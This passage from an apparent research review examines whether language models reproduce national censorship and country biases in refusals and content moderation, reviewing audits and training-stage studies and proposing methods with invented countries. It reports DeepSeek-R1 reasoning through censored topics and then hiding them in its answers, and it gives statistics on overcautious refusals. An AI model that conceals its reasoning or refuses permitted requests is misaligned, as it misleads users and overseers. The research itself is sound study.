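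The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the causes. It lists several possibilities, perhaps in combination, including biases in the training data, side effects of developers' safety methods, and deliberate restrictions. Suzor, one of the Board members who led the work, adds in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. The Associated Press emailed several AI companies for a response, but *AI chatbots may be the most perfect propaganda machine ever invented* (Tang, 2026) quotes none of them on the study.

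Government pressure could realistically lead models to adopt the speech limits of restrictive states. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) cites a Freedom House report that authoritarian governments increasingly press AI providers to censor criticism. Censored text in the training data could have a similar effect without any pressure, and *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of such a bias in every model it tested.

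### Refusals do not follow freedom scores

A much larger study gives less support to the idea that models reproduce each country's speech limits. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025. They prompted the models in 13 languages, using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about hate, politics, religion, sexuality and other risky subjects. They reached the online models through connections in 12 countries and collected over 700,000 replies in total.

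The researchers measured how models answered users, not how they judged posts, though they call this "content moderation". They divide it into hard moderation, which is a complete refusal, and soft moderation, which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers, missing information and falsehoods. In one example of soft moderation, Qwen 3 answered a request about the persecution of the Uyghurs by repeating the Chinese government's position.

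Soft moderation also includes some replies that most people would call answers. When given a prompt claiming that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that it strongly disagreed and explained why. The researchers count this as soft moderation because the model did not go along with the user. The soft moderation rate therefore partly measures how often models object to bigotry.

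Soft moderation was lowest in German, at 14.3%, and highest in Zulu, at 24.9%. But German had the highest rate of hard moderation, at 13.3%. The combined rates were 27.6% for German and 33.8% for Zulu, which narrows the gap between them from 10.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Portuguese had the lowest combined rate, at 22.4%.

These rates don't match how free the countries are. On Freedom House's internet freedom scale, where 100 is the freest, the twelve countries range from 9 for China to 77 for Germany. South Africa, where people speak Zulu, scores 74. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that Germany's strict rules on content may explain the outright refusals, and that the models are overcautious in Zulu because their training data contains so little of it. Both explanations are guesses, but the second fits the earlier evidence that a model's poor command of a language can look like bias.

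The results by location are harder to interpret. Connections through Russia produced the highest overall rate, 33.0%, against an average of 29.8%, but OpenAI's and Google's models were not available there. The online models in the Russian figure were DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate of any model in the study, and GPT-4.1, which had the lowest, was missing. The mix of models could explain the whole difference.

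Comparing locations within one model avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when accessed through India, about 35% through Germany and about 29% through Brazil. So location can matter, but neither a Western narrative about India nor Indian censorship obviously explains why a model would avoid German politics. Adding a location to the prompt did not significantly change the moderation rate for Qwen 2.5, which the researchers ran on their own computers.

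The subject of the statements made a clearer difference. DeepSeek's online model moderated 47% of the prompts about China, compared with 20% for the other online models. Among the models the team ran itself, the Chinese ones moderated 36% of these prompts and the others 22%.

### The provider's home country

These numbers suggest that a model may be most careful about its developer's own country. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* by asking 14 models from 2024 to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supported.

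Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals, but some models refused most often about people from the country where the model was developed. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

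Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship is mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. That fairly describes those five models, but many of the others showed no such pattern. The Gemini result shows that caution about domestic politics need not come from an authoritarian state, as a company may want to stay out of arguments among its customers.

The classifier counted some replies as refusals even though they were not censorship. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that two well-known people had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. Other models said they didn't know the person.

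The team also looked for soft censorship, which they define more narrowly than Lipphardt and colleagues do, as leaving out a crime or an achievement that at least 80% of the models mention. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such facts, so counting only refusals would make it look like the more open of the Chinese models. The evidence for this is thin, because the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures, and most of the models that set the standard were Western.

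### Audits of DeepSeek

Researchers have examined DeepSeek more closely because Chinese law requires its developer to restrict political content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of them. Three older Chinese models refused between 10% and 60%, and the models from outside China refused at most 2.8%.

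The models tended to refuse more in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country made a bigger difference than the language. The gap between Chinese models and others shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so poor technology or general caution can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu think regulation is an important factor, but they do not claim to have proved it.

A refusal can also be hard to spot. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had censored. The model gave an error or a blank reply for only 12 of them. For another 72, about 11%, its written reasoning discussed the topic but its final answer did not mention it.

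These two failures together affected about 13% of the topics, much less than the 36% in the other audit. The audits used different questions and definitions of a refusal, so neither figure is DeepSeek's overall refusal rate. The 72 unusual answers still show that a model can work through a sensitive subject and then produce an answer that hides it.

### Would the same models remove other people's criticism?

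A model might refuse to write a flyer against bin Salman to protect the user, but still classify a flyer on someone's Facebook page as allowed. Another model might refuse because it has learned to treat insulting a king as an offence, and it would also flag the post. The Oversight Board's results would not distinguish between the two models.

The closest evidence comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models the same political request set in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. The result for the fictional place makes it unlikely that this difference is purely an artefact.

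The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests for text that mobilised people than requests for text that only expressed an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. An aversion to criticism therefore cannot fully explain the refusals. But the models also refused to write some criticism, although they could distinguish it from a call to action. Liu and colleagues thus found a gap between what a model recognises in a text and what it will write. If moderation has the same gap, refusals will be a poor guide to moderation judgements.

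Models sometimes refuse to process text that someone else wrote, which is closer to a moderator's work. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers answered questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. There were only 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts, and the models did not label the report as breaking any rule. On a platform, a refusal like this would leave a post without a verdict, as sometimes happened when Llama 3.1 was playing the role of a Saudi.

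The Oversight Board's method provides a little evidence on the other side. The Board used CoPE, a language model built to apply written policies, to sort all the replies into refusals and completed requests, including a great many attacks on Xi, Erdoğan and the other leaders. CoPE agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample of 390 replies, and its errors were not significantly linked to any jurisdiction. However, the task was easy and there were only ten errors, so a modest bias could have gone undetected.

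A direct test would use the flyers and limericks that the models did write. Researchers could swap the names and countries while keeping the criticism equally harsh, then ask the same ten models whether each text breaks a platform's written policy. They could also tell the models that the writer is in Brisbane, Riyadh or a fictional country. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) suggests removing the political content from a request and checking whether the model refuses less often. If it does, it was avoiding politics rather than some other danger.

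If the models that refuse the most requests for flyers about a government also flag the most posts criticising it, the speech limits have carried over into moderation. Such a model would take down a Saudi dissident's post but leave up the same words about Trump, the opposite of what we would expect from a Western narrative.

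## Where would a country-specific slant come from?

A model can learn to favour or disfavour particular countries from its initial training text or from the later training that turns it into an assistant. The language of the prompt can change how strong that slant is. Most of the evidence concerns China, because researchers can trace the Chinese government's wording through training data and compare Chinese models with Western ones. None of these studies traces a moderation judgement to its source, so we don't know which stage made Llama 3.1 so lenient when the prompt gave it a Saudi persona.

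### The text a model learns from

Pre-training uses collections of web pages such as Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages. The model picks up the descriptions of a country that are common in that text, and the narrative explanation for Llama 3.1's leniency relies on this process.

Models are probably more likely to have a slant on countries with few websites of their own, since outsiders write more of the text about those countries. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) presents the amount of online text in a country's language as one factor in how accurately models represent its values.

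Governments can also shape the training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of an open training dataset for long passages copied from state-coordinated news, which they defined as newspaper articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department and articles from a party study app. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

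The team then tested whether such text changes a model. They took Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics, or on random Chinese web pages. Every version then received standard English-language post-training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two sets of documents had weaker effects. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on the most scripted news called it a democracy.

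This is good causal evidence that pre-training text can create a slant that survives post-training. We don't know how large the effect is in commercial models, whose developers mix such articles with far more text of other kinds. The slant also favours a government, whereas the narrative explanation for Llama 3.1 involves an unflattering picture of a country's people. But a model could presumably learn that picture from foreign news in the same way.

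In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt looked for traces of censored text in seven Western models. They first checked Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, and found text from 325 of them. They then gave the models the same Chinese prompts in Simplified and Traditional characters. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones, so switching the script changes which region's writing a prompt resembles without changing its meaning.

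The prompts covered 1,147 sensitive subjects and, for comparison, 491 ordinary nouns. When the researchers asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT's answer mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in Traditional characters described camps and genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but their criteria were generous. They counted a significant difference in refusals as evidence whichever script had more. The models refused 9,835 times when prompted in Traditional Chinese characters and 7,850 times in Simplified, the reverse of what we would expect if censored text made them avoid a subject.

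Their more specific test used a classifier they trained to tell a censored Chinese encyclopaedia from Chinese Wikipedia. Four models wrote significantly more censored-looking answers in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. For one of them, Llama 3.2, answers also differed significantly between the scripts on ordinary nouns, which censorship can't explain. That leaves GPT-4o and two Gemini models as the clearest cases. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost no censored-looking answers in Simplified characters and a substantial share in Traditional ones.

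### The people and rules behind post-training

Developers often use the ratings in post-training to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then tune the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently preferred answers that condemned insults to Islam but treated insults to women as minor, the finished model could flag posts insulting Islam more readily than posts insulting women.

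The raters rarely represent the world's population. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that an early OpenAI model relied mostly on English-speaking raters from the United States and South-East Asia. Raters can also be language models. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for three of the four chat models in their study, so any slant in GPT-4 could have spread to other developers' models.

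Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. After post-training, the models' agreement with Americans rose relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to their agreement with people in Brazil, Germany or Australia. Because the measure is relative, agreement with Chinese people may also have risen, but by less.

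They also found that a reward model called Starling gave higher scores to a chatbot that said it came from an English-speaking Western country than to one from the Middle East or Africa. On questions from Reddit about countries, it rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States. But the chat model its developers tuned with Starling's scores did not seem to share the bias, so a slanted reward model does not always produce a slanted chat model.

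Written rules are another possible source of slant. Ahmed and colleagues describe how Anthropic trained Claude on a list of principles that drew on the UN's human rights declaration and included some meant to capture non-Western perspectives. In China, a model must "adhere to the core socialist values" before its developer can legally offer it to the public. Training a model to meet that rule could also make it stricter about jokes aimed at Xi Jinping, including jokes by people outside China. Pan and Xu found that refusals depend more on the developer's country than on the prompt's language, which is consistent with such an influence.

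### Seven models before and after post-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the stages of training. It compares seven base models, which had only been through pre-training, with the chat versions their developers made from them. Three of the model families were Western (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four were Chinese (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4).

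Each test described a dispute between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers used eight countries, which make 28 pairs, and swapped both the order of the names and the roles of aggressor and defender.

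They also reversed the question, asking which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the original question and its opponent for the reversed one. If it picks China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording or the position of the answer. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios produced the expected reversal often enough, and the main results come from those.

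Bladon and Bent measured the preference in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means no preference, and a positive score means a preference for China. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

| Chinese model | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
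| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

*Preference for China in English prompts, from Bladon and Bent. Rounding affects some of the changes.*

The Qwen base model's score corresponds to a 46% chance of choosing China, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. After post-training, the chance was about 95%, or odds of 18 to 1. The odds therefore rose about 21-fold, although the paper describes the final odds of 18 to 1 as an 18-fold shift.

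All three Western families moved the other way, against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families therefore shifted in the direction their developer's location would suggest, but Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

Among countries with invented names, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, while Mistral favoured Bretherland most. The context explanation can't account for these preferences, because there are no facts about invented countries.

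However, the Western models' preferences did not simply follow a divide between Western and non-Western countries. The models often favoured countries of the Global South over China. Their preference against China was strongest when the other country was Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and weakest when it was the United States. In English, Mistral's chat model disfavoured France, its developer's home country, with a score of −1.46. A slant against China therefore does not justify assuming a similar slant against every non-Western country, and the test did not include Afghanistan or Saudi Arabia.

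### How far the result can be trusted

Seven families are too few to establish a rule about developers. If each family had been equally likely to shift in either direction, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. A t-test, which also takes the size of each shift into account, gave 3.2%, so whether the result is significant depends on which of these reasonable tests is used.

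The measurements also vary in quality. Mistral's chat model, which had the strongest preference against China, gave only 9% of its probability in English to the two permitted answers, and its base model gave them 0.04%. A preference calculated from such a small share may not reflect what the model would normally write. GLM's base model behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on some post-training material, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

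A base model could also have learned a preference but still score as neutral, because it has learned to continue text rather than give opinions, and multiple-choice questions may not reveal the preference. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their best evidence against it is Qwen, whose base model gave nearly all its probability to the two permitted answers and still showed no clear preference.

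The format also affected the chat models. When Qwen had to give reasons before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as the opponent in its written answers. Gemma's score moved further against China, from −1.01 to −4.65. A moderation system that asks the model for reasons could therefore behave quite differently from what the original scores suggest.

All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. The developers don't publish enough about their post-training to show which part caused the shifts, or whether anyone intended them. A company could accidentally change how its model treats China while training the model to be more polite or to refuse less often.

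### The language of the prompt

A moderation prompt may combine English instructions with a post in another language. The post's language can make the model draw more heavily on text in that language, and it can also suggest a country, even if nobody intended it to.

Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine human judges compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt was in. For questions about China, the judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For other questions, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance.

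The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. They report the same pattern in the newest models available in 2026. This is only a correlation, and the sample doesn't include Saudi Arabia or Afghanistan. Arabic is unsuitable for this method because people speak it in so many countries.

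In Bladon and Bent's experiment, French prompts raised the score of Mistral's chat model for France from −1.46 to +0.45. Chinese prompts had less consistent effects. They moved five of the seven chat models towards China, which could easily happen by chance, and lowered Qwen's score from +2.91 to +1.92.

All seven base models also moved towards China when the prompt was in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. Most of these models had no post-training, so this looks like an effect of the text they learned from. However, the Chinese scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which may have caused some of the change.

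The results for Mistral suggest that English instructions don't cancel the effect of a foreign-language post. With everything in English, Mistral's score for China was −3.02. Translating only the scenario into Chinese brought it to −0.03, and translating only the question brought it to −1.09. Bladon and Bent attribute nearly all of the effect to the scenario, although translating the question alone also made a large difference.

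*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models did worse in Chinese than in English on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and attributed this to Chinese-language training text. The result is uncertain because the test used only ten prompts and the difference between languages was statistically significant only for DeepSeek.

Newer models still infer a country from the language of a request. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". All eight translated into Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian or Armenian, and into Arabic when it was in Hebrew. American, Chinese and French developers are unlikely to have deliberately taught their models the same pairings, so shared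 training text about these conflicts is a more plausible source, though the study can't confirm it.

A model may learn such associations without applying them to hate speech. For example, Llama 3.1 missed about as much hate speech after Piot and colleagues translated the posts as before.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The experiments by Waight and colleagues and by Bladon and Bent are compatible, although the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* suggests otherwise. Waight and colleagues varied the pre-training text and kept the post-training the same, and the answers changed. Bladon and Bent compared models that shared their pre-training, and found that post-training changed the answers. Their questions also differed, since Waight's team asked about China's political system, while Bladon and Bent asked models to take sides in invented disputes. Waight's result would conflict only with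 the claim that pre-training contributes nothing, and Bladon and Bent's test can't establish that claim because it may miss preferences in base models.

Post-training may often amplify a slant that the base model already has. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. In the main pre-training data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1. Political documents were rarer in the first set of post-training examples, but the ratio was 6.3 to 1. On most of the eight policy issues tested, the base model leaned in the same direction as the later versions, but less strongly. The study tested left-right politics in English, so attitudes to countries might develop differently.

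The stages also overlap, because developers build reward models from base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed in their values even when trained on the same ratings. A slant that appears during post-training can therefore come from the pretraining text.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) are sometimes cited for the view that developers determine a model's politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian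 and Chinese leaders. Two Arabic-oriented models, one of them from a Saudi company, rated figures associated with human rights and equality lower than models from other regions did.

Models differed even within one country and one language. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. This suggests that developers' choices matter, but those choices include which text to collect as well as how to tune the model. Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify the causes, so the differences they found could come from the text or the tuning.

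Llama 3.1's refusals and its leniency under the Saudi persona may have different origins. Refusals typically come from post-training. The leniency could come from pre-training text about Saudis, from how post-training taught the model to follow role-play instructions, or from both. Running the same posts through the base model would help distinguish these sources, provided that it can answer the question at all. If the base model also missed far more hate speech with a Saudi persona, the pre-training text would be the likelier source.

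## How can bias be told apart from real social and political context?

Researchers can partly separate bias from real context by having a model judge the same posts when the prompt names a real country, an invented country or no country. They can then compare the model's judgements with those of people from the real country. No published study of moderation judgements appears to combine all of these comparisons, although each has been made in some study. The results depend on which local people take part and how freely they can answer.

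### Four steps

The researcher first varies only the country, keeping the posts, policy, instruction, answer format and model settings the same. Let f(x,c) be the probability that the model flags post x when the prompt includes country cue c, and f(x,none) the probability when the prompt includes no country. F(c) and F(none) are the averages of these probabilities over all the posts. The total effect of the cue is F(c) − F(none).

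Piot and colleagues measured a change of this kind and found it statistically significant for every country, including the United States and the United Kingdom. This means the added sentence had an effect, but the country itself may not have mattered.

The second step is to repeat the run with an invented country. The effect of naming any country at all is then F(fictional) − F(none).

The third step brings in people. Let h(x,c) be the share of raters from country c who flag text x, and h(x,none) the share in a mixed panel from many countries, with averages H(c) and H(none). H(c) − H(none) measures how much stricter or more lenient the country's people are than the mixed panel. Subtracting both effects from the total gives

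unexplained change = [F(c) − F(none)] − [F(fictional) − F(none)] − [H(c) − H(none)]

F(none) cancels out, so this simplifies to

unexplained change = [F(c) − F(fictional)] − [H(c) − H(none)]

The model should treat the real country differently from an invented one by as much as the country's people differ from the mixed panel.

The fourth step is to check the posts one by one, because a model's judgments and a group of raters' judgments can change by the same amount overall but on different posts.

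Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) come closest to this logic in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, but they study demographic groups instead of countries. They gave 23 open-weight models 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. The models rated each text first without a demographic profile and then with one, such as a woman or a Black annotator. If a model represents a group faithfully, adding the profile should change its rating by as much as the group's own ratings differ from the average.

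Black annotators rated texts as more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Black profile raised post-trained models' ratings by 0.080, which Occhipinti and colleagues interpret as a stereotype that exaggerates a real difference. But on average, the three race profiles raised the ratings by 0.021. If any mention of race has that effect, the Black profile itself adds about 0.059, close to the real difference. The same correction makes the white profile look more exaggerated, with a fall of 0.047 against a real difference of 0.018, so it doesn't remove all the exaggeration. The study had no neutral profile that could settle the matter, and the second step is meant to supply one.

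### An invented example

Suppose that a model judges 200 sexist posts, and that two panels of people judge them as well. All the figures here are invented.

| Who judges | Posts flagged |
|---|---|
| Model, no country | 80% |
| Model, fictional country | 75% |
| Model, told it is from Saudi Arabia | 68% |
| Mixed panel | 80% |
| Saudi raters | 76% |

*Invented figures. A panel flags a post when most of its members do.*

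Naming Saudi Arabia lowers the model's flag rate by 12 points. Naming a fictional country lowers it by 5, so 5 of the 12 points come from naming any country. Saudi raters' flag rate is 4 points lower than the mixed panel's, so another 4 points match a real difference in opinion. The remaining 3 points are unexplained. A Western stereotype of Saudi men could produce them, but so could anything else these comparisons don't account for.

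This sum assumes that a country label takes off 5 points whichever country it names, and that the effect of knowing something about Saudi Arabia adds to that. Real effects may overlap, since a model that clears a post on reading any country's name can't clear it again because of information about Saudi Arabia. If the effects are instead additive in log-odds, the unit that Bladon and Bent used, the unexplained part falls from 25% to about 18% of the whole change.

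A related case offers some evidence that separate effects don't simply add up. When Occhipinti and colleagues told post-trained models to judge as a Black annotator, the match with Black annotators fell by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the profile was a Black man, the match with Black men fell by only 0.019, a smaller loss than adding the separate effects of "Black" and "man" would predict. A researcher can check whether effects add up for countries by using several invented country names and several real countries whose people judge the posts much as the mixed panel does. If all of them lower the flag rate by about 5 points, adding the effects is safer.

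The unexplained change also differs from the model's error. When the model isn't told a country, it flags 4 points more than Saudi raters do. When it is told that the post is from Saudi Arabia, it flags 8 points fewer than they do. The cue therefore changes the model from slightly too strict by Saudi standards to too lenient, and doubles the size of its error. The mistake affects a Saudi woman who reports one of these posts in the same way whether a stereotype or a quirk of wording caused it.

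Another reason to look at levels as well as changes is that a model that applied an American standard to every post, whatever the prompt said, would show no change in the first two steps. It would look unbiased unless someone compared its verdicts directly with those of the Saudi raters. The model's starting point is not neutral either. With no profile in the prompt, nearly all the models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. The mixed panel should be checked too, because if most of its members are American, H(none) is mainly an American opinion.

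Finally, 200 posts are too few to measure such small gaps reliably. In the five-country data of Lee and colleagues, two random panels of five people disagreed on about 19% of posts. At that rate, two panels of the same nationality would disagree on 38 of the 200 posts, and their flag rates would typically differ by about 3 points by chance. The 4-point gap between the Saudi raters and the mixed panel is therefore not much larger than chance would produce, and the 3 unexplained points can't be more reliable. With 2,000 posts, the typical chance difference would fall to about 1 point.

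### Checking post by post

A fall of 12 points equals 24 posts. If the model flagged all 24 before, now clears them, and changed no other verdict, then going by the averages, the presence of any country label accounts for 10 of them, Saudi opinion accounts for 8, and 6 are unexplained.

Now suppose the researcher looks up the 24 posts and finds that Saudi raters would clear only 6 of them. In the sum, the part that matches the raters shrinks from 4 points to 3, and the unexplained part grows from 3 to 4. The practical result worsens by more than that, because by Saudi standards the model has corrected 6 verdicts and made 18 wrong. It now agrees with Saudi raters on 12 fewer posts than before, a loss of 6 points, even though the averages seemed to account for three-quarters of the change.

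The model is also no better than random selection at picking the right posts. Saudi raters clear 24% of all 200 posts and 25% (6 of 24) of the posts the model picked. In this example, they are a little more lenient than the mixed panel, but mostly about posts the model didn't pick.

The 10 posts assigned to "any label" need the same check. If the model clears 10 posts under the fictional country cue and all of them are among the 24, the label is a reasonable explanation for those 10. If it clears 10 different posts, which it still flags under the Saudi cue, the label explains none of the 24 and the additive sum is wrong. The averages can also hide changes in both directions, since a net fall of 24 could consist of 60 posts newly cleared and 36 newly flagged. The narrative explanation predicts this pattern for a mixed set of posts, with insults to women cleared and insults to Islam flagged.

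Occhipinti and colleagues give a real example of two groups with different opinions producing the same average rating. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment containing swearing about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Both groups' ratings averaged 0.375. The men all chose the second or third of five grades, while two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle grade and one found it very offensive.

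The researchers therefore compare whole distributions with the earth mover's distance. This is the least total movement, counted in steps along the scale, that turns one set of answers into the other:

distance = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 4
similarity = 1 − distance ÷ 4

P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of answers at or below grade k. These shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The distance is the sum of the differences between them, 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, so the similarity is 0.75, even though the two groups have the same average grade. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a similarity of 0.91 to the men when told to judge as a man, but only 0.67 to the women when told to judge as a woman.

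Averages over groups can mislead in the same way. Across all groups, profiles barely changed how well the post-trained models matched people, but they improved the match with white and male annotators and worsened it with Black, Asian and female annotators. On the offensiveness task, the closest of the three to moderation, telling a model to judge as a Black woman lowered its match with Black women by 0.087, the largest effect in the study.

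Adding a profile can bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without capturing how that group differs. The models had rated workplace emails as much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 against 0.58. Nearly any profile raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to those of the people it described. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differs. A country cue could appear to improve a moderation model in the same accidental way, for example if naming any country made an overly strict model more lenient.

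### Which fictional country?

Adding any words to a prompt can change a model's answers, just as taking any pill can affect a patient. To test for this placebo effect, *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) gave four models of that period some cues that were culturally meaningful and some that weren't. Both kinds were used on tasks where culture should matter and on supposedly neutral ones, such as general knowledge questions. Every model except GPT-4 changed its answers significantly with both kinds of cue on both kinds of task. The researchers conclude that cultural prompts are a doubtful way to detect bias in models this unstable. They also found that a fair number of the "neutral" questions depended on culture, so some of the changes may have been legitimate.

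Researchers need to know whether a placebo effect follows a pattern, as well as how large it is. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude with irrelevant information in place of demographic details. Some of the resulting changes were larger than those from the demographic details, but they followed no clear pattern, whereas the demographic changes were more systematic. If naming an invented country in a moderation test changes a model's decisions on 20 posts, it matters whether the changes go in no particular direction or the model clears 20 posts about women.

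An invented name may still suggest a real nationality, as "Zhaodong" and "Bretherland" did in the test by Bladon and Bent. They also invented four names that were not meant to suggest any real place, Terluna, Voskara, Drethia and Melvoni. A moderation test could use both kinds. A name like Terluna would show the effect of adding any label, and their Arabic-sounding name, Al-Nuriyah, would show that effect plus the effect of whatever the model associates with Arab countries in general.

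In the invented example, suppose that Terluna lowers the flag rate by 5 points and Al-Nuriyah lowers it by 7. No facts exist about Al-Nuriyah, so knowledge of its laws or slang can't explain the extra 2 points. Guessing that a country with an Arabic name resembles its neighbours may be sensible, but it is still a guess from a regional image, which is what the narrative explanation describes.

The wording of the cue should vary too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to give a model an identity. They differ in how the prompt assigns the role ("You are", "Think of" or a mock interview) and how it conveys the identity (a plain description, a labelled field or a name such as "Ms. Garcia"). A Saudi name would be a poor country cue because it usually reveals the person's sex and suggests a religion.

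Pandey, Saha and Choudhury warn in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that sensitivity to wording, the settings for choosing each word and the difficulty of a task can all produce results that look like bias. To avoid this, they use inverse prompting, which asks the model to recognise a group instead of answering as one. To adapt this method to moderation, a researcher could show a model the verdicts of two unnamed panels and ask which one is Saudi. A model that succeeds at this but fails when told to judge as a Saudi would seem to have the knowledge but not apply it.

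### Which context is relevant?

Raters can say what people in a country think of a post, but their ratings don't establish which facts about the country should affect a verdict. A model can also use a true fact badly. Human rights law offers the most developed answer to which facts should count and how to use them.

In October 2012, experts at a United Nations meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action on incitement to hatred. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) published the text in its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan is not purely Western. It grew out of workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago, and activists from Asia met in 2018 to discuss its use in their region, according to FORUM-ASIA (2019).

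The plan lists six factors for deciding whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime. In an invented example, a Buddhist monk with 50,000 local followers posts, "Don't buy from Muslim shops this week. Make them feel it." The monk posts this either in Sri Lanka in early 2018, shortly before the anti-Muslim violence there, or in Chile at the same time.

| Factor | What it covers | Sri Lanka | Chile |
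|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation at the time | Hostile posts about Muslims are spreading | No comparable tension |
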